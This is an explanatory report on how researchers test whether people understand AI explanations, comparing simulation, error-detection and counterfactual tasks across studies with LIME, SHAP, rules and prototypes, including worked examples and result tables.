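# Measuring whether users understand AI explanations: why different objective tasks give different results

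## What it means to test whether someone understands an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models intelligible to the people who use them. Many models are black boxes, meaning that people can see their inputs and outputs but can't follow the calculation in between because it has too many interacting parts. For example, a lending model may take a majority vote among a hundred decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of facts about borrowers. Over the past decade, researchers have developed many ways to explain such models. An explanation is information shown to a user about why a model gave a particular output (a local explanation) or how the model works in general (a global explanation).

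Whether an explanation works depends on what readers learn from it, so evaluating one requires testing people. A common method is to set tasks with right and wrong answers, such as predicting the model's output for a new case, finding a change to the case that would alter the output, or judging whether a given output is wrong. Researchers use all of these tasks to measure understanding, but the same people can do well on one and badly on another, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with another.

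### What users see: kinds of explanation

A feature is one item of a model's input, such as a symptom, a word or an income. Feature-weight explanations list the features that mattered for an output and how strongly each one pushed it up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give the example of a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds. Their method, LIME, calculates the weights by making many altered copies of the input with parts removed, running the model on each copy, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights therefore describe the model's behaviour only for inputs close to this patient's and may be quite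 wrong for another patient.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also produces feature weights but makes them add up. In their notation the output for an input $x$ is

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

where $\phi_0$ is the base value, the prediction one would make knowing none of the features, and each other $\phi$ is the contribution of one of the $M$ features. To find a contribution, SHAP brings the features in one at a time, records how much the expected output moves when a given feature arrives, and averages that movement over every possible order of arrival. In one lending model the base value was a 32% risk of default, and having three or more dependents lowered a particular applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The remaining contributions account for the rest of the distance to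 that applicant's final figure.

A rule instead gives conditions under which the model will very probably produce a certain output, whatever the rest of the input contains. For a model that sorts film reviews, a rule might be that the model classifies any review containing "tedious" as negative. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested a rule method called Anchor, which searches for such conditions by sampling inputs similar to the one it is explaining. When its conditions don't hold, a rule gives the user no information about the model's output.

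Prototype explanations show how an input resembles examples from the training data. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built a bird classifier that compares patches of a photograph with stored patches from its training pictures. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match to a stored clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The user sees the matching patches side by side. Unlike LIME, which approximates a model from its inputs and outputs, this classifier uses the comparison to reach its decision.

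The last kind, the counterfactual explanation, shares its name with a kind of test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how their circumstances would have had to differ for the decision to change. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Formally, a counterfactual explanation gives the actual values of certain variables, other values for them, and the output that would have followed with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The applicant learns nothing about the model's internal workings, which Wachter and colleagues consider an advantage because a layperson could hardly reason with millions of interconnected variables. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (2026) applies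 the idea to systems that serve several people at once. There, the explanation identifies which of the group members' past interactions are responsible for an item being on the group's list.

Researchers show users a counterfactual explanation, whereas in a counterfactual task they ask users to work out the counterfactual themselves. A researcher would ask the applicant what output the model would give at £45,000, or what change would turn the refusal into an approval, instead of providing the sentence about £45,000. A study can use both or only one. For example, a researcher can show feature weights and then set a counterfactual task, or show a counterfactual explanation and then ask for a plain prediction.

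### Claiming to understand and being able to show it

The easiest way to find out whether an explanation has worked is to ask users. Subjective understanding is how well users say they understand a system, usually by rating their agreement with a statement such as "I understand this decision algorithm". Objective understanding is how well they perform on tasks with right and wrong answers. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a survey of 97 user studies, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) warn that the two measures often give different results.

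In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) designed a study to observe the disagreement as it happens. The idea came from the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named the "illusion of explanatory depth", a common form of overconfidence in which people think they know how a bicycle or the tides work until someone asks them to explain it. Chromik and colleagues suspected that explanations of AI models might contribute to the same illusion.

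Participants played private lenders on a fictional crowd-lending site. Each saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with the model's predicted risk of default for each. Red shading marked the facts that raised the prediction and blue shading marked those that lowered it, with stronger colour for larger SHAP contributions. Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did it alone online. Both groups repeatedly rated their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant grasping the relative importance of the features and 7 meant also grasping the effect of particular values and how they interact.

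| Participants rated themselves after... | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| exploring the SHAP explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| taking an eight-question test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's average rating from 4.33 to 4.75. After the results came in, the group's average fell to 3.64, lower than before they saw any explanation. Between exploring the explanations and the end of the study, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their ratings by at least one point.

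The test scores suggest that the early confidence was too high. Six of the eight questions asked which of five bands the model's prediction would fall into, and two asked participants to pick the request with the highest or lowest risk out of three. Guessing would yield about 1.9 correct answers on average (six chances of one in five plus two chances of one in three). The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66. Both results were statistically significantly better than guessing, but only by about one question.

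The final drop in ratings may partly reflect discouragement at bad marks, which the study cannot rule out because it had no group that saw flattering or neutral results. But the moderated participants' ratings had already fallen from 4.60 to 3.95 when they tried to write down how the model worked, before they received any marks. The online participants' ratings hardly changed at that stage, perhaps because they put less effort into the writing. They spent 6.7 minutes on it on average, against 10.9 in the moderated group. Taking the test did not lower ratings in either group, so people apparently could not tell from the questions how badly they were doing. A study that collects ratings after a test without giving participants their marks may therefore still collect overconfident ratings.

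Users' ratings of an explanation cannot replace a test of understanding, any more than their ratings of their own understanding can. Hase and Bansal asked trained undergraduates to rate the quality of explanations and found that the ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped on a counterfactual task. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions. Designers can still use ratings to learn other things, such as whether users feel informed.

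### The proposal to use simplified tasks

Choosing the test is a separate problem. Much of the current practice goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim criticized researchers for judging interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed replacing it with three levels of evaluation, which differ in the resources they require and in how directly they bear on real use.

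The most direct test is to watch the intended users do their actual job. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, researchers can give it to doctors and see whether their diagnoses improve. This is strong evidence, but it takes a lot of experts' time, which is expensive. Researchers can also evaluate an explanation without any people by measuring some formal property of it, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that shallower trees are easier to follow. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had supported the assumption. This report focuses on the approach in between, in which real people do simplified tasks. Lay people can take part, so the pool of participants is larger and the study costs less, and the experimenter can control how hard the task is.

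They suggested three experiments of this intermediate kind. In one, people choose the better of two explanations, which measures opinion because there is no right answer. The other two have right answers. In forward simulation, also called model simulation, a participant gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if that output is factually wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the participant also gets the output and has to say what must change for the model to produce a different one.

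They include a form of error detection under forward simulation rather than listing it separately, citing a test in which people must tell a model's true output from a corrupted one. This is arguably closer to checking an answer than to producing one, and later researchers have generally treated the two as different tasks.

Doshi-Velez and Kim require the simplified task to "maintain the essence of the target application", and their whole proposal depends on this condition. They listed how to guarantee it among the open problems. They also imagined a large matrix with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and in each cell how well people did at that task with that method. Such a matrix would be unnecessary if the same method were best for every task.

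Of the 97 studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, 25 measured objective understanding and 22 measured subjective understanding. Only nine measured both. Explanations mostly raised subjective understanding, but their effect on objective understanding was mixed. Some studies found a benefit, while others found none or even harm.

In the survey's table of objective measures, 19 studies used forward simulation, five asked participants to change an input to produce a given output, and one asked them to predict when the model's output would be wrong. A few others asked which features the model used, or whether raising a particular feature would raise the output. These counts depend somewhat on how the tasks are classified. For example, the table lists Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test under questions about the effects of single features. Even so, most of this literature has in practice measured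 "objective understanding" as the ability to predict outputs. Only three studies are listed under both forward simulation and changing inputs, so there is little evidence on whether the two tasks give consistent results.

### Three friends and four restaurants

The task types are easier to compare with an example in which three friends want to eat together and have each rated four restaurants from 1 to 5. A system adds up each restaurant's ratings and recommends the one with the highest total. This is a smaller version of a scenario with five friends and ten restaurants, used in an experiment in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues, 2025).

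| Restaurant | Friend 1 | Friend 2 | Friend 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The participant sees the ratings but not the totals, and may also get an explanation. A rule-like explanation would be "the system recommends the restaurant with the highest total rating".

*Simulation.* Which restaurant will the system recommend? The answer is A, with 11.

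In an *error detection* task, the user judges whether the system's recommendation is right. Suppose the screen shows B as the recommendation. This is wrong by the system's own rule, because B has 9 and A has 11. Checking a recommendation against that rule is called verification. Asking whether the three friends would have had a nicer evening at B would use a different standard of error, and knowing the rule perfectly would not be enough to answer.

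*Counterfactual.* Which one of these changes would alter the recommendation?

| Change | What happens to the totals | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 cuts A from 4 to 1 | A falls to 8, B still has 9 | B |
| Friend 1 raises D from 1 to 5 | D rises to 9, A still has 11 | A |
| Friend 2 cuts C from 3 to 1 | C falls to 5, A still has 11 | A |
| Friend 3 cuts B from 3 to 1 | B falls to 7, A still has 11 | A |

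Only the first change works. Friend 1's new enthusiasm for D is the largest change on the list, but it still leaves D two points short.

Someone who knows the rule and can add will get all three questions right, so in that sense the questions test the same knowledge. But they require different work, and a participant who misunderstands the rule may still answer some of them correctly. The explanation can also interfere by giving away an answer. Suppose the participant had read the counterfactual explanation "If friend 1 had given A a 1, the system would have recommended B." They could then answer the counterfactual question by remembering that sentence, so a right answer would be no evidence that they know about totals.

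### Level differences and ranking differences

When researchers report that task types "give different results", they may mean either of two things, and the consequences are not alike.

Suppose one group of participants gets the restaurant system's rule in words and another gets a bar chart of the ratings. The group with the rule answers 90% of simulation questions and 60% of counterfactual questions correctly. The group with the chart answers 80% and 50% correctly. Both groups score 30 points lower on the counterfactual task. This is a level difference, meaning that one task type yields higher scores than another. But the group with the rule scores ten points higher than the group with the chart on both tasks, so a designer who ran only one task would choose the rule in either case.

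If the chart group instead got 70% of the counterfactual questions right and the other scores stayed the same, the rule in words would still be better for simulation, but the chart would be better for the counterfactual task. This is a ranking difference, meaning that which explanation does best depends on the type of task.

Neither comparison shows whether the explanations helped. That requires measuring the explanation effect, which is the difference in score between people with an explanation and people without it, or between the same people before and after they see it. A level difference can exist even when every explanation effect is zero, because one task may be easier to guess or involve less arithmetic.

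Hase and Bansal tested how well students predicted a model's output before and after seeing explanations, and their results hint at both level and ranking differences between tasks. Before any explanation, students were correct 69.7% of the time on forward simulation and 63.1% on the counterfactual task. On forward simulation, LIME produced the largest gain, 5.7 points, while accuracy fell by 2.6 points with prototypes. On the counterfactual task, prototypes produced the largest gain, 9.5 points, while LIME added 5.3. The order of the two methods therefore differed between tasks, but only the 9.5-point gain was statistically significant, and the margins of error on the other effects were wide enough that the true order could be reversed. Ranking differences are much harder to establish than level differences because they require reliable estimates for at least two explanations on at least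 two tasks, whereas a level difference can be found by comparing two average scores.

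## Model simulation: predicting what the system will do

In a simulation test, people study some of a model's outputs and then predict its outputs for inputs they haven't seen. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares this to applying to graduate school. Applicants can't observe how an admissions committee thinks, but they can read past applications, see which ones succeeded and try to predict the next decisions. If the committee also gives reasons for its decisions, and applicants who read them predict better than applicants who don't, then those who read them have learned something about how the committee decides.

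### How a test runs

Hase and Bansal tested several models this way, including one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Participants went through four stages:

1. They studied 16 sentences, each with the model's output and the correct label.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new sentences and could not look back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
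4. They predicted the outputs for the new sentences again.

Only a match with the model's output counts. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, so a participant who sensibly predicted "negative" would lose the point. The score, simulation accuracy, is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[s(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of test inputs, $s(x_i)$ is the participant's prediction for input $x_i$ and $f(x_i)$ is the model's output. The term in brackets counts as 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. Subtracting the stage 2 score from the stage 4 score gives the explanation effect. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, use a ratio instead. They divide the accuracy of people who trained with explanations by the accuracy of people who trained without them, so a result above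 1 means that the explanations helped.

### Four controls

Hase and Bansal used four controls that no earlier study had combined. Without these controls, an explanation can look useful even when people have learned little about the model from it.

**Explained inputs and tested inputs are different.** Otherwise, an explanation could give away the answer. The LIME explanations in this study included a predicted output, so anyone who saw one beside a test sentence could have copied it. Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme case, the "Trojan explanation", which highlights the first word of the input when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Participants who noticed this code would score 100% without learning anything about how the model works. Three earlier studies had tested participants on the same inputs that were explained to them.

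Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, keep the explanation beside the tested input and adjust the score afterwards. They studied explanations in ordinary sentences, which leak very often. One question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the explanation said they were "likely to be exhausted", which all but names the answer, "exhaustion". By their estimate, explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Their method first checks whether a test-taker (in their case a language model) can name the output from the explanation alone, and sorts the items into leaking and non-leaking groups. In each group it takes the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy from the input alone, and then it averages the two groups:

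$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Weighting the groups equally keeps the leaking items from dominating the score. This only partly corrects for leakage, because a leaking explanation still raises the score on every question the test-taker couldn't answer without it.

**The test contains as many wrong outputs as right ones.** The film-review model was right 81% of the time, so someone who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would predict 81% of its outputs on an ordinary sample of reviews. Hase and Bansal balanced the test so that this person would score 50%. As a result, participants see far more of the model's mistakes than they would in everyday use, so their scores don't estimate how often they would predict its outputs correctly in practice.

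Another solution is to pick a task where people have little idea of the right answer. Colin and colleagues did this in one experiment with leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) used a model that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people get right only about 60% of the time.

Balancing stops a person from scoring well just by knowing the right answers, but a person who makes the same mistakes as the model can still score well. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, with language models as the test-takers. The test-takers saw a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the model's outputs. The model got half of the test items wrong, yet the test-takers scored above 0.7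 on several datasets. Predicting the model's answer on every item it got right would earn only 0.5, so on those datasets they must have matched at least 40% of its errors. People could plausibly do the same, since a sarcastic review may fool both a reader and a model.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this, but it allows leakage again. When Poché and colleagues hid the names, a dummy explanation that revealed only which class each label stood for beat every real method of the same type. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden names.

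**A no-explanation baseline shows how much people learn from the examples alone.** In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), people predicted how a model would answer questions about pictures. Training to familiarise them with the model improved their predictions, but explanations didn't. If people had only been compared before and after a session with explanations, the whole improvement might have been attributed to the explanations.

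Hase and Bansal used the first round of predictions as their baseline. Colin and colleagues object that the same people then see the same material again, always in the same order, so practice may account for part of any gain. This is a fair criticism, since Hase and Bansal had no group that went through the examples twice without explanations. Practice probably didn't inflate the results much, because most of the explanation methods produced no real gain on this task. Colin and colleagues also object to showing participants the correct labels, which may bias them and aren't needed to predict the model's output.

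Their own solution was to put different people in each condition, which takes many more participants (1,150 crowd workers, against 32 students in the earlier study). They also added a placebo, an image with highlights unrelated to the model, in case any extra material makes people pay more attention. One of their models distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. After three rounds of training, people without explanations correctly predicted its outputs 62.9% of the time, and people with the placebo 61.4%. People with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that mattered to the model, reached 84.1%, a difference that extra attention can't account for.

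**Participants must answer every item.** Suppose the word "tedious", from the earlier rule about film reviews, appears in five of 100 test reviews. A participant who may skip items can answer only those five and score 100%. If the same person has to guess the other 95, they will score about 52 or 53%. The second score is a much better measure of how far the rule helps someone predict the model.

### Keeping the explanation in view or taking it away

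Even when participants are tested on inputs they haven't seen explained, researchers must decide whether to show them an explanation of the new input, or of the model as a whole, while they answer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to predict what a simple formula would estimate for the price of a New York apartment. Some participants could see the number by which the formula multiplied each feature as they answered, so in principle they could work out the estimate exactly. Those who saw a formula with two features predicted best, while those who saw one with eight did worst of all, apparently because the display overwhelmed them. A test like this measures how well people can read and apply an explanation, which is reasonable if real users will also have it in front of them.

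If the researcher removes the explanation, participants have to remember what they learned from it, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants said was hard. A low score may then mean that the explanations taught them nothing, or that they forgot what they had learned. To make remembering easier, Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the training examples during the test, and Arora and colleagues set one test item after every two training items instead of saving the whole test for the end. Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole problem, because even in Arora and colleagues' study, participants who had seen the feature weights of a simple linear model during training predicted 54.5% of its outputs correctly, against 53.1% for participants who had seen no explanations, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely.

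In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well the same people predicted a model's output with an explanation on screen and without one. Their 335 participants predicted which of two labels the model would give to a wine, a person's income or a patch of forest, each described by five features. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One group never saw explanations. Another saw importance scores, which show how much a feature contributed to the output but not which label it favoured. A third saw ordinary feature weights, which the researchers call attributions. After ten training cases, participants predicted 18 cases with the explanation on screen and 18 without it, then repeated the whole session.

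| Group and test condition | Wine | Income | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw explanations | 61.3% | 68.4% | 58.0% |
| Importance scores, on screen | 65.4% | 80.1% | 61.7% |
| Importance scores, removed | 69.1% | 73.7% | 58.6% |
| Attributions, on screen | 83.8% | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| Attributions, removed | 66.7% | 79.7% | 56.6% |

In the forest results, participants were almost perfect with attributions on screen, but without them they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. They had learned to read the bars but apparently nothing about the model that they could use without them.

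The results on the other two datasets look more encouraging, but the pairwise tests only weakly support the general trend of lasting learning that Bin Rawshan and colleagues report. Only one of the six comparisons between people who had lost their explanations and people who had never had any was statistically significant (importance scores, on the wine data). The researchers had also screened out another 165 people who failed questions about the task and the display, so a less selected group might do worse.

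### How people arrive at their predictions

To find out what participants were doing, Bin Rawshan and colleagues first asked 20 students to think aloud while they made predictions. They heard four strategies:

- Some students picked a few features that seemed to matter in general and ignored the others. One decided that acidity had little influence on the wine model and stopped looking at it.
- Some looked at whichever features had the largest importance scores in the current case and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values.
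- Some added up the evidence for each label, often by comparing only the longest bars.
- A few looked for patterns in the importance scores themselves and ignored the feature values. This is a misreading, because a feature's importance depends on its value.

The researchers then wrote a computer model of each strategy, with limits on memory and attention, and checked which one best matched each participant's answers in the larger study. When attributions were shown, the adding strategy was the best match for everyone except those whose answers looked more like random guessing. After the attributions were removed, 32 to 65% of participants kept adding, depending on the dataset, and the rest relied on a few favourite features. Participants given importance scores were more divided. Between 37 and 39% added up evidence, supplying the missing directions from memory, and they predicted best. Another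 22 to 35% ignored the explanation and relied on their favourite features. About 14% of participants overall matched random guessing better than any of the four strategies. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the strategies were inferred from patterns of right and wrong answers.

The strategies also explain the forest scores. The forest attributions were SHAP values, which add up to the model's output, so someone can get the prediction by comparing the red bars with the blue ones, without knowing whether higher ground raises or lowers that output.

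### What happens when the explanation is partly wrong

An explanation can stay on screen without giving away the answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with artificial data in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Their 200 participants saw wavy lines and predicted whether an AI would label each one A or B. Every line had either a peak added somewhere, which meant A, or a valley, which meant B. The rest of the line rose and fell by similar amounts, so the added part was hard to spot. The explanation marked its location with coloured shading, but participants still had to look at the line and work out that peaks and valleys mattered. The lines didn't represent anything, so general knowledge was no help.

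The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they could control exactly how correct the explanations were. For one group, the shading covered the whole important stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55% of that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the right answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

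| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55% correctness than at 100%. It differed little between 70 and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of ten points or more. The comparison between 85 and 100% was inconclusive, as the data fit anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points. The shading may stop being useful below some threshold between 100 and 70%, but the study doesn't establish where that threshold is.

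Participants' results differed widely, which the averages don't show. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test lines right, which someone guessing would do less than 1% of the time. Many of the others stayed close to 50%. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. The faulty shading seems to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the system, rather than making everyone slightly worse. At 55%, the results look much like guessing, which would give an average of 50% and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

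Every group in this study saw an explanation, so the study measures how much a more correct explanation helps compared with a less correct one. It can't show whether the badly shifted shading drew people away from the right place or just didn't help, because it had no group without shading.

### Good predictions from the wrong rule

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to describe the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers in the fully correct group, 12 named the peaks and valleys. Nine named something else, such as the overall trend of the line, and two said they had found no pattern or only described the shading. Some of these people may have learned what a shaded A tends to look like but couldn't put it into words, which is hard to do for an abstract squiggle. Others may have found a rule of thumb that gives the right answer for most lines. A prediction score records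 only the answers, so it can't separate these cases. The researchers therefore describe simulation as a test of the ability to predict, one of several abilities that make up understanding.

If the study has the controls described above, a high score is good evidence of that ability, but only for inputs similar to those tested and with the same help available. The forest participants would have seemed to know their model well if the bars had never been removed. Predicting a model well also doesn't guarantee that someone will notice its mistakes. The people who best predicted Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment model were no better than others at correcting its large errors.

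Low scores also need careful interpretation. Sixteen examples may be too few to learn from, which is one reason Pruthi and colleagues replaced human students with AI models that could train on thousands. Arora and colleagues add that simulation is demanding because the participant has to know how all the clues in an input combine. Someone who has learned that "my" and "family" push the hotel model towards "fake" may still be unable to predict how it will classify a review full of other clues, though they would have a good idea which words to change.

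## Counterfactual tasks: working out what would change the output

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed asking people what must change to alter a model's output. They also allowed for "related variants", and researchers now use the name "counterfactual task" for at least three tasks. Participants may predict the output for an altered input, choose which of several listed changes would alter the output, or make the change themselves. These tasks require different reasoning, and participants who guess will score differently on each.

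### Predicting the output for an altered input

Hase and Bansal dropped the original version because asking people to invent their own edits is hard to do at scale. They showed students a sentence from a film review, its correct label, the model's output and an altered version of the sentence, and asked what the model would output for the altered version. In one item, the earlier example "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Students answered every item twice, first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original sentence. For this sentence, LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a small negative one. The edit kept both positive words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", which is about as negative, so the output should have stayed positive, and it did. Among students with LIME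 or prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six before.

This is still a simulation task, because the participant reasons from an input to an output, but they already know the output for a similar input and can concentrate on the difference. Suppose a model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Changing one feature $x_r$ by $\Delta$ changes the total by $w_r\Delta$, so someone who knows the original total needs only one multiplication and one addition. Someone who knows only that the original output was "positive" can tell whether the total will rise or fall, but not whether a decrease would be large enough to change the output.

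The reference point is less useful when the explanation doesn't cover what changed. In another item, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human events" became "devoid events", and the model's output switched from positive to negative. The Anchor explanation of the original was a rule that sentences containing "bittersweet" are very probably positive, which no longer applied once that word was replaced. Across all the explanation methods, only seven of 13 answers to this item were right. Anchor finds conditions that are enough to produce an output, but the students needed to know which conditions the output depended on.

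Hase and Bansal chose edits that left the model's output unchanged half the time. Someone who guesses at random, or always answers "no change", therefore averages 50%. Without this control, "no change" could be a very good guess, because small edits often don't affect the output.

Small differences in the question can make the task much easier or harder. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, changed one feature and asked whether the model's numerical output would fall or not. The correct answer is

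$$y^* = \mathbb{1}\left[f(x + \Delta) \geq f(x)\right]$$

which is 1 if the output rises or stays the same and 0 if it falls. For the additive model above, a participant needs only the sign of one weight and the direction of the change. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, set a more laborious version, in which participants judged whether changing one observation about an imaginary alien would alter whether a recommended meal suited it. They had the alien's preferences as a set of rules, but nobody told them whether the meal suited it in the first place, so they had to work that out too. Guessing would earn 50% here as well, because the researchers balanced the answers. Researchers also use this kind of task with language models: in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the test is to predict a model's answer to a changed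 question, with and without an explanation of its original answer.

### Choosing the change from a list

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) describes a questionnaire about a neural network that detects students "gaming" an algebra tutoring program, or exploiting the software to get through problems without learning. The network's input is a grid of which of 24 features were present in each of five consecutive actions. The explanation shows the patterns that the network associates with gaming. Participants see a grid and the network's label for it, then choose the one change that would reverse the label, from options such as "add v07 to action 2" or "remove v19 at action 4".

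A counterfactual task requires reasoning backwards from a desired output to an input that would produce it. If the label is "not gaming", an efficient participant looks for a pattern missing only one cell, then for the option that fills it. A less efficient participant can predict the output for each option, which turns one question into several simulations. A short list of options therefore lets people avoid some of the backward reasoning.

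The score is the share of questions the participant answers correctly, so guessing among four options gives 25% on average. Poorly chosen options can raise this considerably. In the earlier example of the three friends, two of the four changes lowered the rating of a restaurant that was already losing. Anyone who realises that a lower rating can't help a restaurant can rule those two out and guess between the others, which gives a 50% chance of being right without knowing that the system adds up the ratings.

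### Making the change oneself

The third task is closest to the original proposal. Participants edit the input themselves, for example by moving a slider or, in Arora and colleagues' study, by rewriting a hotel review without changing its meaning. The researcher runs the model on the edited input and usually counts the edit as a success if the output flips. Participants have to decide what to change and by how much, with no options to try out.

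The chance level for this task depends on how many of the possible changes would work. The three friends gave 12 ratings, and each rating could take four other values, which makes 48 possible single changes. Only two put a different restaurant clearly on top (friend 1 or friend 2 lowering A from 4 to 1), while six others produce a tie. Someone changing a rating at random would therefore succeed about 4% of the time. Random changes might succeed far more often for an input that the model only just classified as positive. Researchers can estimate the chance level by making many random changes and running the model on each changed input.

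### Rules, weights, wine and mushrooms

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested the same people on predicting outputs and on changing them. This team also ran the earlier experiment with wine, income and forest data. For this study they used two small neural networks, one that sorted wines by quality and one that sorted mushrooms by edibility, each from six attributes. They renamed the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

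Some participants saw weights, a list of numbers to multiply the attributes by. A positive total meant Type 2 and a negative total meant Type 1. Others saw rules in a flowchart that compared one attribute at a time with a cut-off. A third group saw one or the other at random. Both explanations were approximations of the network as a whole and agreed with it on 90% of the cases in the study.

The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked. They identified three strategies for predicting an output and four for changing one:

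| Explanation | To predict the output | To change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Multiply and add, roughly | Estimate how far the total is from zero, then divide by one attribute's weight |
| Weights | Judge by eye whether the influential attributes are high or low | Move an influential attribute until the total feels as if it has crossed zero |
| Rules | Follow the flowchart from the top | Push an attribute across a cut-off on the path |
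| Either | (none) | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

In the main study, 340 people recruited online gave about 27,600 answers. Each made 40 predictions, with feedback after every one, and then tried to reverse the network's output in 40 cases, without feedback. To reverse it, they could move one attribute's slider and were told to move it "just enough". The explanation was on screen for half the cases in each session.

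With the flowchart on screen, the rules group correctly predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs and 74.8% of the wine outputs. Without it, they predicted 63.9% correctly on both. The weights group did about as well without the weights as with them. On wine, they correctly predicted 72.3% of outputs without the weights, better than the rules group without its flowchart. On mushrooms, they predicted only 65.6% correctly with the weights on screen, well below the rules group with its flowchart. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the rules did better on mushrooms because the relationships in those data are less linear and the flowchart was slightly smaller.

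Participants did worse at changing outputs than at predicting them. On wine, the weights group succeeded 43.6% of the time and the rules group 26.8%. On mushrooms, the groups didn't differ significantly in the slider task, although the rules group had led by 13 points in prediction. The 50% chance level applies only to the predictions, so a success rate of 26.8% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

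### Why working backwards is harder

Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the inverse reasoning that the slider task requires. To predict an output from weights, people need only decide whether the total is above or below zero, and a rough estimate will often do. To reverse the output, they need to know how large the total is. They then choose an attribute $r$ and change it by slightly more than

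$$\Delta x_r = -\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{w_r}$$

One student, working with a total of 290 and a weight of 90 for height, divided 290 by 90, got a little over 3, and considered reducing the height by 4. To predict the output, the student would only have needed to notice that 290 is positive. When the weights were not on the screen, the same student found the total too hard to work out.

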